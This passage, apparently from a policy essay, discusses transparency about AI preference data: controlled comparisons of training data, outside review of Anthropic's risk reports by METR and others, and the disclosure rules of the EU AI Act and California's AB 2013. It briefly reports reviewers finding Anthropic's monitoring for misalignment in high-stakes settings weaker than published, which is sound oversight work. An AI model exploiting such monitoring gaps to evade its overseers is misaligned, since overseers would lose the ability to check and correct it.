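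A frontier developer could train two copies of one of its SFT models, one on a public preference dataset such as HelpSteer3 and the other on its private data, and publish both scores. If the loss and tuning effort were the same, the difference would show how much the private data added over the public dataset. The developer would reveal the size of its advantage but none of its preference pairs. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether the advantage came from better prompts, better labels or more data.

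### Showing the evidence to outside reviewers

Casper and colleagues suggest disclosing privately to auditors what would be risky to publish. This could address nearly every reason for secrecy, because a reviewer can examine contracts, user conversations and dangerous answers without publishing them. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish.

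METR's reviews of Anthropic show what such access can achieve. They concern risk and the pace of research, not the causes of a model's gains, but they also involve judging claims that rest on private evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the unpublished version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

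A reviewer can also catch plain mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". For that review, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate.

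Deeper access has so far come with more secrecy. Anthropic shared much more internal data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check how METR reached those conclusions from the evidence.

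The difference between public and private wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A developer that publicly attributed most of its gain to better data could be leaving out just as much.

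Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. Cotra adds that this lets outsiders judge the reviewers and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Other developers can also learn from detailed evidence, though Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent this.

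Attribution may be easier to review than risk, because a few numbers can provide most of the evidence. A reviewer could ask a developer to train a small internal model on each combination of the old and new loss and the old and new data. The reviewer could then check the tuning and seeds and publish the four scores. The preference pairs and even the loss formula could stay private. Outsiders would know how much each change contributed to that model's performance, but not what was good about the new data, and they couldn't use the new data or loss themselves. The developer could pick a favorable comparison, so the reviewer should choose which changes to test.

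Companies can use their own models as additional reviewers, as Anthropic did for its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude spent 24 minutes comparing a draft with internal messages, documents and code. Its review, which Anthropic published, described repeated failures in a system for keeping certain data out of training and the leak of some evaluations into the training data. Such leaks complicate attribution because they can make new data look better than they are, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap in 2025. But a model reviewing its own developer isn't independent, and Claude's review acknowledged the conflict of interest.

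### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it includes preference data. Developers must list their main data sources, state whether they used data from users, and name models that generated synthetic data. Naming those models could show which model wrote or labelled the answers. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

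The template is too coarse to show much else about preference data. It has three size bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons come to about 1.1 billion tokens, so a developer with a few trillion tokens of web text could add or remove a dataset that size without leaving the middle band. Developers also don't have to publish labelling instructions, agreement rates or rules for making pairs.

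California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they trained on. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, so it should cover preference data. The unofficial guide *California AB 2013*, from plainstamp, lists 12 required categories of information, including the sources of the data, their purpose and the number of data points in general ranges. The statute also requires developers to state the types of labels, any cleaning they did and whether they used synthetic data. A conscientious developer could reveal quite a lot about its preference data this way.

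The largest developers seem to have revealed little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents by the deadline, in varying detail, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and lacking details of specific datasets. The law allows this because it requires only a "high-level" summary. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define this term or provide a way to enforce compliance.

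Perkins Coie reports that the law's sponsor wanted to help consumers, rather than researchers, decide whether to trust an AI system and compare it with others. The law covers not only large companies but also individuals who substantially modify a system for public use (Goodwin, 2025), so a student who puts a DPO-trained model online might have to file a summary. That would take little time if the student used a documented public dataset.

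xAI sued over even this modest requirement on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets (Mintz, 2026). A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

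Lawmakers could make both summaries more useful by adding a separate entry for preference data, with the number of pairs, the share labelled by people, the models that wrote the answers and the main filtering rules. Open-recipe projects already publish all of this, and Meta published most of it for Llama 2. But the more specific the entry, the stronger a company's claim that it contains a trade secret. Requiring companies to give the details to a regulator or an approved reviewer instead might be easier to defend in court, but outside researchers would then see only what the regulator or reviewer could publish.
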